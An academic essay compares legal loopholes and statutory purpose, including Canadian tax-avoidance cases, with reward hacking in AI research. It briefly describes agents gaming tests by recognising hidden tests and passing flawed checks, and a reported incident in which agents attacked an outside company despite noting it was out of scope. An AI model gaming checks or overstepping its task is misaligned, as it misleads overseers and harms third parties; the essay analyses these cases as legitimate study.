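The compromise claim starts from the fact that legislators want several things at once. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court said that "no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs". The Court added that deciding what to sacrifice for an objective is the essence of legislative choice, so a judge frustrates the legislature's intent if she assumes that whatever advances its main objective must be the law. John Manning developed the point in *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?* (2006). In *Are We All Textualists Now?*, Kovner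 (2025) quotes Manning's observation that a compromise may require means that are not the best way to achieve the main goal.

This argument is convincing in some cases. A firm of 60 workers also struggles to pay an accountant, and paying it the subsidy would advance P1. But the legislature set the limit at 50 workers. A judge who ordered the payment would give supporters of the subsidy something they had failed to win.

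The textualist argument is harder to apply to B. Suppose the bargain was between Ada, who wants to help with fixed costs, and a colleague who wants to save public money. B spends 120 units and helps no firm that bears its own fixed costs. It is worse than A for both of them, so it ranks below A however their two aims are weighed. Where the bargain stopped matters when a manoeuvre serves one side at the other's expense, but it can't justify a manoeuvre that neither side has any reason to want.

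Suppose now that the bargain was between a party that wanted a subsidy for every employer and a party that wanted none. B moves money towards what the first party wanted. Whether the owner upsets the bargain depends on how the rule that each company counts separately got into the provision, and the text would be the same however it got there. If the first party gave up a threshold of 100 workers in exchange for the rule, B is part of what that party obtained, and a judge who refuses payment takes it back. If a clerk copied the rule from the company register to save paperwork and nobody considered it, B gives the first party a gain it never negotiated.

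Textualists can answer that judges have no reliable way to tell the stories apart and should treat every clause as if somebody had bargained for it. Seidenfeld's *Textualism's Theoretical Bankruptcy and Its Implication for Statutory Interpretation* quotes a similar warning from Manning that judges who rewrite a clear but messy statute to fit some background purpose risk upsetting a complex bargain. This is a good reason for caution in court, but it concerns what judges can know. If the clerk's story is true, B is still a loophole, though perhaps one that a cautious judge should leave open.

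The compromise claim also fits awkwardly with the existence claim, because the Court in *Rodriguez* assumed that legislation has purposes. The two claims can be reconciled if only individual legislators have aims. A statute's wording might then result from those aims without anyone having aimed at it, as a market price results from what buyers and sellers want. But people who call the text a bargain usually also mean that the parties agreed on it, and parties to an agreement often share an understanding of its terms that they never write down. The bare bargain (P3) matches the text exactly only if the legislators had no such unwritten understanding.

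### What the legislature enacted

Even a known and unanimous purpose might have no legal force. If Ada, Ben and Cora had all written in their diaries that they wanted P1, they would still have voted only on the provision. Seidenfeld quotes Scalia: "It is the law that governs, not the intent of the lawgiver." Scalia also thought it unfair to hold people to what a lawmaker meant but did not announce, and the owner of the 120-worker firm could read only the provision, not the diaries. Nelson quotes Scalia's comparison with the emperor Nero, who supposedly posted his edicts so high on the pillars that people couldn't easily read them.

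On this claim, judges have no power to enforce an unenacted purpose, so the court must pay the owner. B may still be a loophole, because the purpose can exist and B can defeat it even if judges can't enforce it. People most often complain of a loophole when they think the law allows the manoeuvre. A textualist who wants the owner to win therefore needs only the claim about authority, and doesn't have to take a position on whether groups have minds.

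Seidenfeld attacks the authority claim with an argument from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that it makes no sense to give anybody the power to make law unless the law they make is the law they intended to make. Seidenfeld imagines a case in which conclusive evidence proves that every member of Congress understood a provision to mean X, but a textualist judge applies her usual methods and finds that the public would most likely have read it as Y. If she enforces Y, he says, she substitutes her own reading for the law that Congress understood itself to be making.

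Goldsworthy (2021), though a leading defender of legislative intent, supplies a possible answer in *Multimember Legislative Bodies and Intended Meaning*. People sometimes mean to say one thing but say another, so every legislator could have meant X even though together they said Y. In that case, Seidenfeld's example shows that something has gone wrong, but not who should bear the consequences.

His intent is also narrower than purpose, because it covers how legislators understood the words and excludes what they wished for. His example, which Katz also uses, is the ban on sex discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Even if most members would have preferred the bill without the ban, they knew they were voting for a ban.

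Applied to the subsidy, this leads to a result like MacCallum's. If compelling evidence proves that all the legislators took "company" to mean a business with an owner of its own, Seidenfeld would have the court refuse to pay for B. If they took it to mean any registered company and did not foresee what owners would do, he would have the court follow that understanding and pay. The second case is the more typical loophole, so the owner can still get his money even if the defence of discoverable intent succeeds completely.

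### A wish for a new law

If the text is all the legislature agreed to, the proxy reward and the true reward are identical, so, as under P3, B can't be a reversal. A taxpayer who calls B a loophole is then saying only that the legislature should change the law.

That may explain some complaints, but it doesn't explain why people complain of loopholes. Somebody who thinks the threshold should be 80 workers also wants a new law, but nobody would say that a 60-worker firm without a subsidy has found a loophole. The complaint about B is that the owner gets the money without being the sort of employer the money was for, and this refers to an aim. A strict textualist has to say that the speaker invented the aim, and that the two complaints differ only in the speaker's politics.

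Scalia and Garner argue that applying an unwise statute as written gives the legislature a reason to repair it and to draft more carefully next time. Vermeule (2003), in *The Judiciary Is a They, Not an It*, objects by applying Shepsle's phrase to judges, who are also many people rather than one. Strict reading leads to better drafting only if judges in general keep it up, and Vermeule doubts that they can, given how long they have disagreed about method. A single judge who pays the owner in the hope of improving future drafting may cost the state 120 units without having that effect.

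### Purpose in textualist practice

Few textualists hold that a statute is only its words. Scalia and Garner call the purpose of a text a vital part of its context. They note that "nail" means one thing in a regulation on beauty salons and another in a building code, and that a reader needs some idea of what the regulation is about to tell which. But they say judges must derive purpose from the text and describe it as concretely as possible. Judges may then use it to choose between meanings the words can bear, but not to contradict the text, except to correct an obvious drafting error.

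The exception for drafting errors is a problem for the claim that a legislature has no intention beyond its text. Goldsworthy discusses an Arkansas statute that, read literally, repealed all laws. The state's supreme court decided that the legislature had meant to repeal all laws in conflict with it, and that the author or typist had dropped the last few words. Scalia and Garner apparently approve of the decision. But a text can be wrong only by comparison with something else. Goldsworthy argues that if the legislature intended only to enact those words, it did so perfectly and there was no error to correct.

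A reasonable reader can see the misprint, as Scalia and Garner would say, but she sees it because she can't believe that anyone meant to abolish all the laws of Arkansas. In the terms of reward hacking, the court found the proxy defective by checking it against a true reward. To do this, the court had to assume only that the legislature wanted to keep having laws.

The paper split isn't absurd in that way, so the exception doesn't apply. The subsidy's purpose, described as concretely as the text allows, is to pay companies with fewer than 50 workers, and B qualifies. The result could change if the provision said only "employer", without adding that each company counts separately. It would then be ambiguous whether three companies under one owner are one employer or three. A textualist could look to the evident aim of helping small employers, count the three as one and, like a purposivist,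 refuse to pay.

Nelson, who considers himself a textualist, thinks the two camps disagree less about goals than they claim. He argues that textualist judges also try to work out what the legislature meant, but prefer firm rules to open-ended standards, in their own methods and in the laws they interpret. One can defend that preference without denying that purposes exist, because judges who look for the purpose afresh in every case may make more mistakes than judges who stick to the rule. The textualist who pays the owner for this reason accepts some loopholes in exchange for fewer errors elsewhere.

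Kovner, a federal trial judge who once clerked for Scalia, finds that the Supreme Court's recent practice goes well beyond Scalia's limits. *Fischer v. United States* (2024) concerned a statute that punishes anyone who destroys documents needed in an official proceeding or "otherwise obstructs" one. Prosecutors had used the second part against people who broke into the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The majority limited that part to interference with documents, records and similar objects. One of its reasons was that Congress had passed the statute to close a gap exposed by the collapse of the energy company Enron. The law had punished people who persuaded others to shred documents, but not people who did the shredding themselves. The majority thought it would be peculiar if Congress had hidden a much wider offence in the provision that closed this gap.

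The majority called this reasoning "history" and "context". Kovner calls it an inference about what a reasonable legislator would have done, and says the text doesn't reveal whether a Congress shocked by Enron wanted a narrow remedy or a broad one. In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), a case about shorter sentences for some drug offenders, the majority relied on the aim of separating serious offenders from others. The dissent opened by describing a reform meant to reduce prison populations. Each side then accused the other of arguing from purpose.

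Kovner's remaining example is *Mellouli v. Lynch* (2015), which she argued for the government and lost, so she isn't a neutral source on it. The deportation statute covers convictions under any law "relating to" a federally controlled drug. The Court had to decide whether a Kansas drug conviction made a foreigner deportable when 9 of the 306 drugs on the state's list weren't on the federal one. It said no, partly because the government had historically required a link to a drug on the federal list. Kovner reads this as a guess about how far Congress wanted to go, and Scalia joined the opinion.

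Ekins and Goldsworthy, in a passage that Goldsworthy quotes, say that judges who deny legislative intentions always end up relying on them when they read actual statutes. Kovner's cases support this claim. Judges can't do without purposes, but that doesn't prove that legislatures have them.

### One imagined author

Doerfler explains how judges could need the idea of congressional intent even though it is literally false. When children playing cops and robbers say that Mary has a gun, the statement is right within the game if she is holding a twig and wrong if her hands are empty. He argues that statements about what Congress intended work similarly. Readers pretend that the statute has a single author, and a claim about her intention is apt if they would make it about anyone who had written those words.

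His example is in effect a loophole that nobody takes seriously. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to end certain military operations within 60 days unless, among other things, Congress "has declared war". Read literally, this exception would cover every later president, because Congress declared war on Japan in 1941. Everyone understands that the declaration must come after the fighting in question began, because the Resolution is plainly meant to stop presidents from waging war without Congress's approval. Readers can infer that purpose even if Doerfler is right that Congress has no mind of its own.

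Under the pretence, a judge may base her inferences only on what is obvious to both legislators and the public, because a statute addresses both. Doerfler accuses both textualists and purposivists of treating statutes as messages between legislators, on which judges eavesdrop. On his view, a judge who consults committee reports can hardly refuse to consult speeches and popular news reports, which are far more familiar to most citizens. Representative Mann's assurance to the House about "vice as a business" would then lose much of its force unless the public had also heard it.

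The subsidy's imagined author evidently cares about the size of employers, since she limits the subsidy to companies with fewer than 50 workers. She doesn't mention ownership, so P2 is a less natural guess than P1. But she also writes that each company counts separately, which readers could take as either a deliberate choice or a convenient rule for ordinary cases. The inference against B is therefore weaker than the inference about the 1941 declaration. As with Hart and Sacks's reasonable legislators, the inference against B gives the owner a standard before he splits his firm only if nearly all readers would draw it.

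## Whether AI research has a true reward to point to

Sceptics can easily question appeals to a legislature's purpose, because its many members compromise and then disperse. AI researchers seem better off, since the person who wants something from an AI system is often a single designer who is alive and can say what she wants. How much better off they are depends on what they mean by "true reward", which varies across three settings. In a toy environment, it is a formula the researcher wrote. In a task with a later check, such as hidden tests, it is the result of that check. In work on general-use systems, it is what a person or a society wants, and researchers usually assume that these wants exist and take the form of a reward function.

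### Formulas and hidden tests

When a researcher writes a true reward into a simulation, it certainly exists and is the only one. Laidlaw and colleagues scored their self-driving cars by everyone's total commuting time, so within that experiment blocking the on-ramps was indisputably bad. The small-firm subsidy became just as easy to judge once P1 had numbers. But we can't conclude from the simulation that a city should care only about commuting time, or from the numbers that P1 is the subsidy's purpose.

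Hidden tests come closer to real work. Suppose an agent has to repair a program until it passes a set of tests. It could cheat by adding code that recognises those tests and returns the expected answers. Researchers can catch this by running tests the agent never saw, and can treat the result as the true reward. They wrote the hidden tests before the agent began, so nobody can accuse them of inventing the standard afterwards.

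However, hidden tests can also fail to measure what the task is meant to achieve. If the task is to sort a list of customers, and the hidden tests check only that the names are in alphabetical order, a program that deletes all but one customer will pass. Anyone who calls that a hack is relying on a further aim, keeping every customer on the list, which the tests don't check.

Terminal-Wrench, a collection of recorded attempts by AI agents at command-line tasks, has separate labels for whether an automatic checker rewarded an attempt and whether the agent used an exploit to earn the reward. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) worked with a cleaned version in which the checker had rewarded 5,902 attempts, 2,386 of them for exploits. That proportion doesn't measure how often agents cheat unprompted, because the agents behind those exploits were told to cheat.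 If the checker's verdict were the true reward, all 5,902 attempts would be equally good. Whoever labelled the exploits had to know what the tasks were for, because the checker had rewarded those attempts too.

### Working out what a person wants

Belenky and colleagues apply the same distinction to everyday use, calling a user's intent the true reward and her prompt the proxy. Her intent includes which options she has already rejected, and the prompt conveys only part of it. An agent asked to "make it fast" might produce fast code that nobody can maintain, which follows the prompt but violates the intent.

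This is the mismatch account with a user in place of the legislature, and it also assumes that the user already had an intent for the code to violate. That is reasonable for unmaintainable code, which most users would reject at once. It is less clear that an intent is a complete reward function. Belenky and colleagues conclude from Skalse and colleagues' theorem that every non-trivial proxy has exploits, but the theorem concerns reward functions that score every policy, including random mixtures. A three-word prompt doesn't score every policy, and the user's intent probably doesn't either, though her intent may still rank the two versions of the code she has to choose between.

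An agent that can't see the user's intent might try to infer it from what the user does, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person wants. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π.

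Suppose an assistant observes a woman who can spend each evening reading a novel or playing a game on her phone, and she always plays the game. All of these pairs fit:

| Reward for the game | Reward for the novel | How she chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | She takes the option with the higher reward |
| −1 | 0 | She takes the option with the lower reward |
| 0 | 0 | She plays the game whatever the rewards are |
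| 1 | 3 | She goes by the first ten minutes, when the game is more fun |

The first three rows follow the paper's construction, and the last is the ordinary case of someone who wishes she read more. An assistant that assumes the first row will recommend more games, and one that assumes the last might offer to lock the phone. Watching her for another year won't show which row is right, because all four predict the same choice every evening.

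Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general theorem that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can be defined to produce the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. They also apply an earlier result about regret, meaning how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. Whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the largest possible in that environment under some reward function it can't rule out.

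Most of the paper is about why preferring the simplest explanation fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Every compatible pair generates the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour. The pairs in the first three rows are close to that minimum, because a few short instructions will build them from the behaviour. A pair that describes someone's biases realistically needs a longer program. Reversing both the wants and the planner also turns a realistic pair into one of similar length, in which she wants the opposite of what she wants in the realistic pair and always picks what she likes least.

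This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that favours the realistic pair. But it is hard to avoid the conclusion that an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, which the observer can't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

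Judges also need such assumptions. The subsidy's text is equally consistent with a legislature that wanted P1 and drafted carelessly and one that wanted P3 and drafted exactly. Hart and Sacks's presumption that legislators are reasonable limits what judges can assume about both what the legislators wanted and how well they pursued it.

The theorem limits what an observer can learn about the woman's true reward. She may still have one, and she may know that she would rather read. Only someone who thinks that wanting is just a pattern of behaviour has reason, from the theorem, to doubt that a true reward exists.

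### Whether there is only one set of wants

A person can also want different things at different times. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine that Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food, and she is sincere both times. In another version, the assistant learns during training that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging healthy meals. She ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified at the start if she had known this would happen.

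In one simple formal example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them now, but seeing them would make him a conspiracy theorist who always wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by his present preferences, and each later one scores 100 by his new ones. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at that step, then over three or more steps it does best by always showing him the material. If it scores every step by what he wanted at the start, it does best by never showing it to him. But if he started as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would have the system keep showing him conspiracy theories.

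Both of Bob's reward functions are fully written out, but the mathematics doesn't determine which one should count. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. If the numbers described piano lessons that Bob hated at first and later loved, many people would favour the lessons.

They call a case normatively ambiguous when no policy is best under every reward function the person might come to have. This resembles the test for several admissible purposes, but it is harder to satisfy because it requires one policy that is best overall. Even in an ambiguous case, one policy can be clearly better than another. For example, if the system could also wipe Bob's hard disk, he would presumably rank that below being left alone, whatever he thought about conspiracies.

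Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining the objective when people's preferences change. Each either rewards influence that people would object to or is so restrictive that in many settings only inaction counts as optimal. They suspect that there is no definitive notion of the best policy, but they are "cautiously optimistic" because people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

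A judge looking for a legislature's actual intent knows which day matters, because the legislature voted on a particular day. No such date determines which of Alice's preferences is authoritative, although she tried to set one with her first instruction.

Even at a single moment, a person's wants may not form a reward function. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that the usual approach treats preferences as static, complete, and independent of context and of other people. Completeness means that for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a job near her mother and a more interesting one abroad may have no preference and still not be indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra €100 a year for the job abroad should decide it, but it probably wouldn't. A reward function has to score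 the two jobs as unequal or tied, and neither describes her wants correctly. Katz and Sandroni's law has the same difficulty when it lets a man choose freely between pain and the loss of his manuscript.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values rather than simply looking them up. The woman with two job offers may have no preference until she has thought about what she owes her mother. She then constructs one much as a judge constructs a statement of purpose, but she does it for herself, while Radin's judge makes a choice and attributes it to a legislature. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cover many topics briefly and don't claim to have a decisive argument for any single thesis. But their point about completeness is strong, because one clear example is enough to show that a reward function can misdescribe what someone wants.

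In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) denies that human values define a unique, static target. He argues that these values differ between people, conflict within one person, and change over time, partly because of the AI systems that researchers are trying to align with them. But different targets can still imply the same judgment of a particular act, and Großmann accepts that developers can specify narrow objectives, such as keeping an agent to a list of approved actions.

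### From wishes to written standards

If a user's preferences are such a poor target, designers may prefer to write down how a system should behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them. This avoids treating one person's passing wishes as the true reward, but it makes the designers' position much more like a legislature's, because the standards would have many authors, who would compromise, and people would later disagree about their purpose. Großmann similarly objects that proposals to derive principles from a fair process replace the search for the right values with a search for the right process.

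In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay written mostly in 2024, Caputo (2026) welcomes the resemblance to law. He compares AI models to judges because both must apply general words to situations their writers didn't foresee. His main example is Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model, instead of human raters, ranks possible answers by a written list of principles. Caputo likens the list to the moral principles that guide Dworkin's ideal judge.

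Caputo describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked roughly a thousand members of the public to help write such a constitution and reduced their suggestions to 75 principles. About half overlapped with the company's own list. The participants fell into two groups that disagreed on important points, such as whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and the majority's choices prevailed. A textualist could object, as she does with statutes, that the people who wrote this constitution agreed on little beyond its words.

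Radin's problem of choosing a level of generality also arises in AI research. "Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI" tests a single principle, roughly that the model should do what is good for humanity. The resulting model was better at detecting harmful content than one trained on human ratings, though more specific principles gave more control over particular behaviour. The good of humanity is the kind of aim that Smith rules out as too abstract, and the model could apply it only by interpreting it. The paper acknowledges that this interpretation presumably comes from the model's training data. A judge who appeals to the common good also has to interpret it, but she has to defend her interpretation in a published opinion.

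Caputo's remedy draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that people can often agree about a case without agreeing on the reason. Caputo suggests showing people sample cases based on principles they have chosen. When people who started from different principles give the same answer, designers could use that case as a fixed point in training. Ada and Ben could supply such a fixed point for the subsidy, since both rank the paper split (B) last, for different reasons.

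The proposal still needs testing, and Caputo recognises a difficulty that Sunstein had raised. Any two cases are alike in countless ways, so somebody has to decide which similarities matter before a model can extend the answers to new cases. Three companies with one owner resemble three companies owned by cousins who share an office, but whether that resemblance matters depends on the subsidy's purpose.

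### Asking the author

Many people at a laboratory work on a reward, but the laboratory can avoid some of Congress's difficulties by putting one engineer in charge of a training task, much as Doerfler's company left legal strategy to its lawyer. The engineer's account of the task's aim can then count as the laboratory's. This is harder when the reward comes from thousands of comparisons by hired raters, because nobody has authority to say what the raters collectively meant.

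Compromise matters less when an instruction has only one author. A user who wants a flight that is both cheap and short also has to give up some of one aim for the other. But she didn't negotiate the wording of her prompt with an opposing party, so an agent that follows her purpose over her literal words doesn't break an agreement. It only has to find out how much more she would pay to save an hour.

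One person's chain of purposes is just as long as a legislature's. Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest flight to her sister's wedding. She wants a cheap flight, but she also wants to attend the wedding and stay on good terms with her sister. An agent that books a flight landing after the ceremony defeats the purpose of the trip. An agent that buys no ticket and sends the sister the fare as a present acts on too general a purpose. The user can say which purpose she meant if the agent asks, and Caputo notes that some agents already stop to consult the user when they face a choice they can't resolve. The owner of the 120-worker firm can't consult the legislature in the same way before he splits the firm.

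Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to a user's answers, because speaking is a kind of behaviour. To learn from those answers, an agent has to assume that people usually mean what they say about their own wants. A sceptic about statutes can accept this modest assumption, because her doubt is about whether a legislature has any wants to report.

A more serious difficulty is that the user may have to decide on the spot what they want. Caputo quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who wrote that rule-makers have "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". A rule-maker who has never imagined a situation may have no settled aim about it. OpenAI's researchers could have said at once that they didn't want a burning boat circling in a lagoon. But if the agent had found a legal shortcut that made the race dull to watch, they might have had to think about it,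 and their answer would have been a new decision. That decision would still have had authority, because the race was their project. Congress can also make a new decision by overriding a court, as Caputo points out, but the members who do so may not be the ones who passed the statute.

Timing then matters as much as it did for the owner who split his firm in March. Großmann warns that intentions are easy to reconstruct after the event, so people can call almost any harm "unintended" if nobody fixed the intention independently of the outcome. He compares this with negligence law, which judges an act by what the person could have known at the time. He wants researchers to judge AI systems against a target they fixed beforehand. A designer who invents her objection after seeing the result is in the same position as the judge who announces the subsidy's purpose a year late. This may not matter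 for training, since she can change the reward for the next run, but it matters if she wants to say that the system defeated an aim she already had.

Sometimes evidence of the aim predates the act. Großmann cites METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so they should continue. The agent's remark can't prove what OpenAI intended, but it shows that the agent could work out a limit on the task before the outcome was known, without a full account of what OpenAI wanted.

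Asking beforehand has its own weakness, because the system that asks may have shaped the answer. If it shows Bob conspiracy theories for a month and then asks whether he wants more, he will sincerely say yes.

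## What courts do when they must name a purpose

Tax law in some countries requires judges to say what a provision is for, even though they can't ask the legislature the way an agent can ask its user what she wants. The general anti-avoidance rule in Canada's Income Tax Act lets a court refuse a tax saving to someone who complied with every word of the provisions they relied on. Before refusing, the court must name the purpose of those provisions and find that the transaction defeated it. Several judges often do this in the same case and give written reasons, so one can check how far they agree.

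### Canada's three steps

Parliament enacted the rule in 1988, after years of closing loopholes one at a time. Justice Rowe tells the history in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023). Advisers found gaps in the Act, and Parliament filled them with longer rules that had gaps of their own. In 1985–86 corporate tax revenue was $1.2 billion below the first forecast, apparently in large part because companies used losses from other years in unexpected ways.

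The Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada Trustco Mortgage Co. v. Canada* (2005) divides the rule into three steps. A court can refuse the saving only if:

1. the taxpayer obtained a tax benefit;
2. the transaction was an avoidance transaction, meaning that nobody could reasonably regard its main purpose as something other than the benefit;
3. the transaction was abusive, meaning that it frustrated the "object, spirit or purpose" of the provisions the taxpayer relied on.

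The taxpayer has to disprove the first two, and the government has to prove the third. The court starts by assuming that a benefit within the plain words of the Act is not abusive. It may find abuse only if no one could reasonably conclude that the transaction was consistent with the provisions' purpose. If abuse is unclear, the taxpayer gets the benefit of the doubt.

As stated, this is close to the strictest test for a statute with several admissible purposes, under which a manoeuvre is a loophole only if it conflicts with all of them. The Court also limits how general a purpose can be. Judges must draw it from the provisions in dispute, read in context, and may not look for an overriding policy of the whole Act. Otherwise, the Court says, judges would be making tax policy and taxpayers couldn't plan. Smith excludes the common good from a statute's possible purposes for a similar reason.

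### A purpose close to the text

Canada Trustco, a mortgage lender, earned substantial taxable income from leasing. In 1996 it bought trailers for $120 million, using about $100 million in borrowed money, and leased them back to the seller through an intermediary. The intermediary deposited an amount equal to the loan to cover the lease payments, so Canada Trustco ran little risk. As the owner, the company could claim capital cost allowance, a yearly deduction based on what a business asset cost. It claimed about $31 million for 1997. A company officer had recommended the deal in a memorandum because the deductions would shelter its other leasing income.

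The government argued that the allowance was meant for people who really put money at risk. The Court held instead that the allowance's purpose was to give a deduction based on the cost of the assets, and that "cost" meant the amount paid. Where Parliament wanted risk to affect the cost of an asset, it had said so expressly. The lender won in all three courts.

The Court's choice between two purposes decided the case. The purpose it named does little more than restate the text, and the lender couldn't have defeated it, just as the owner of the 120-worker firm can't defeat the bare bargain (P3) by splitting his firm on paper. Under the government's purpose, which is one step more general, the deal looks like a loophole.

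The Court also compared the deal with normal business practice and found it not very different from an ordinary sale and leaseback. The Court used ordinary practice as a reference point, like the base policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, but it took similarity to that practice as a sign that the lender had kept within the provisions' purpose.

The Supreme Court of Canada applied the same principles on the same day in *Kaulius et al. v. Minister of National Revenue* (2005) and reached the opposite result. Investors had bought into a partnership to use losses that an unrelated lender had built up. The Court held that the provisions were not meant to let a taxpayer preserve a loss and sell it to an unrelated party.

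The commentator Bauer told *Investment Executive* that this approach would let judges rule against taxpayers simply because the judges disliked the deals. Radin would have expected the same. But *Canada Trustco* is some evidence against this prediction, since the lender won even though the officer's memorandum made the tax motive plain.

### Buying a company for its losses

*Deans Knight* concerned a Canadian drug research company that was running out of cash. It had about $90 million in unused losses and other deductions but no income to set them against. A Canadian company can carry losses forward to later years, but it loses that right if someone acquires control of it, unless it continues the same or a similar business. Courts had long read "control" in this provision as legal control, which generally means owning enough shares to elect a majority of the board.

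The company made an agreement with an investor, Matco, which worked as follows:

1. The company moved its assets and debts into a new parent company, so that only the tax deductions remained.
2. Matco paid about $3 million for a debt that it could convert into 35 per cent of the votes and 79 per cent of the equity. It also guaranteed the parent at least $800,000 for the remaining shares, though the parent didn't have to sell them to Matco.
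3. Without Matco's consent the company could not issue shares, pay dividends, sign contracts or do anything except pursue a venture that Matco would find.
4. Matco found an investment manager who wanted to buy high-yield bonds. The company raised $100 million from the public for this business and deducted nearly $65 million of its old losses and other deductions from the income.

The planners had read the law closely. The agreement could have given Matco legal control if every shareholder had signed it, so Matco's managing director bought 100 shares through a holding company that didn't sign.

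Everyone accepted that the plan complied with the text. The judges in the three courts that heard the case described the restriction's purpose in four different ways.

| Judges | Purpose of the restriction | Abuse? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax Court | To prevent new people from manipulating a company's losses through effective control of its actions | No |
| Federal Court of Appeal | To restrict losses when someone acquires actual control, by legal control or otherwise | Yes |
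| Supreme Court majority | To prevent unrelated parties from acquiring a company so as to use its losses against income from another business, for the benefit of new shareholders | Yes |
| Supreme Court dissent | To restrict losses when someone acquires legal control | No |

Ten of the twelve judges found abuse, so they agreed more about the result than about how to state the purpose. The first two rows of the table are the most surprising, because they differ by little more than a word. The appeal court said it accepted the trial judge's approach and was only replacing the word "effective", which had caused confusion. But it ruled the other way because it thought the agreement had given Matco control of the company, whereas the trial judge thought the company had taken part freely.

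Justice Côté, who dissented, also argued that the company should win even under the purpose the majority identified, because in her view Matco had only arranged the deal and never really acquired the company. Judges can therefore agree on a statute's purpose and still disagree about whether a deal defeats it.

The majority faulted the other three versions for describing a legal test, which is how Parliament pursued its aim, instead of why it wanted a restriction at all. Justice Rowe called the control test a "rough proxy" for Parliament's broader aims, and he meant much the same by this as Skalse and colleagues do by a proxy reward. Parliament chose a measure that was easy to apply and worked in most cases, but Matco's advisers found a case where it failed.

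### What Parliament had said

The majority supported its version of the purpose with a record that went back half a century. In 1958 Parliament allowed companies to use old losses against income from a different business, unless new owners had acquired more than half the company's shares and the company had stopped carrying on the business that made the losses. A senator explained that without this exception, people could easily buy companies for their losses.

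By 1960 a tax writer had noticed that a buyer could escape the restriction by acquiring a single share before the end of the company's financial year. In 1963 the finance minister, Walter Gordon, told the House of Commons that people with profitable businesses were buying empty companies to use their losses. He said that "surely this was never the intention of parliament". Parliament replaced the threshold for new owners with a test of control.

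This is the same kind of evidence as Representative Mann's assurance about "vice as a business", and there is more of it. Gordon described the problem 45 years before Matco's deal, so no judge in 2023 could have invented it for the case. The company also had some warning, since the prospectus for its public offering mentioned a risk that the tax authorities might successfully challenge the deductions. Justice Côté replied, fairly, that such warnings are common and prove little.

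But Gordon was talking about people who bought companies outright. He didn't say what should happen if an investor got most of the benefits of ownership by contract and left the majority of votes with someone else. His speech is therefore good evidence of what Parliament wanted to prevent, but much weaker evidence of how far it was willing to go to prevent it.

### The dissent

Justice Côté's argument rests on that gap. Since 1988 some provisions of the Act have used a wider test, control in fact, which covers influence of any kind, but Parliament kept the narrower test for losses. In her view Parliament "often intends to do precisely what it actually does", so she inferred that it wanted the restriction to apply only to legal control. She accused the majority of inviting "unbounded judicial discretion".

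She also relied on *Alta Energy* (2021), an earlier tax treaty case in which she had written for the majority and Justice Rowe had dissented. The Court held that Canada had deliberately left an exemption open to companies resident in Luxembourg, even those with little real business there. She argued that a taxpayer does nothing abusive by using a gap that the legislature could foresee and left open.

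The majority answered that Parliament had other reasons to prefer the narrow test. A bank that lends on harsh terms to rescue a struggling company may gain enough influence to count as controlling it in fact, even though nobody is trading in losses. The narrow test spares such companies and is easier to apply. Parliament's rejection of the wider test therefore doesn't prove that it wanted to permit deals like Matco's.

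As with the subsidy's rule that each company counts separately, the question in *Deans Knight* is whether somebody bargained for the narrow test or it was merely convenient. Here, though, there is a record to consult, and it suggests the test was chosen for convenience. It includes several people who wanted to stop companies from selling their losses and nobody who wanted to allow it.

The dissent in *Deans Knight* is stronger on consistency. In *Canada Trustco* the Court declined to read risk into the meaning of "cost" partly because Parliament had mentioned risk elsewhere. Parliament had also mentioned de facto control elsewhere, but the majority in *Deans Knight* gave that much less weight. The best distinction between the cases is probably the evidence of purpose. The Court inferred the purpose from the scheme of the provisions in *Canada Trustco*, while in *Deans Knight* ministers had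 described the abuse in advance.

In both cases the important choice was between the narrowest purpose and any broader one. One could describe the restriction on losses as a way to stop trading in loss-making companies, to tax people on their own income or to protect public revenue, and Matco's deal looks bad under all three. The deal is acceptable only if the purpose is no wider than the legal test, just as the paper split is acceptable only if the purpose is no wider than the bare bargain.

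Canadian law can allow a court to name a purpose that only repeats the enacted words, but Smith excludes such purposes. In *Deans Knight*, the majority and the dissent both accepted that a provision's text sometimes fully explains its purpose, though the majority added that a court must show this by asking why the provision exists.

### Where the doubt goes

If a court may find abuse only when the opposite view is unreasonable, the company's loss is odd. An experienced tax judge and a member of the Supreme Court both found no abuse, and the majority did not call their view unreasonable.

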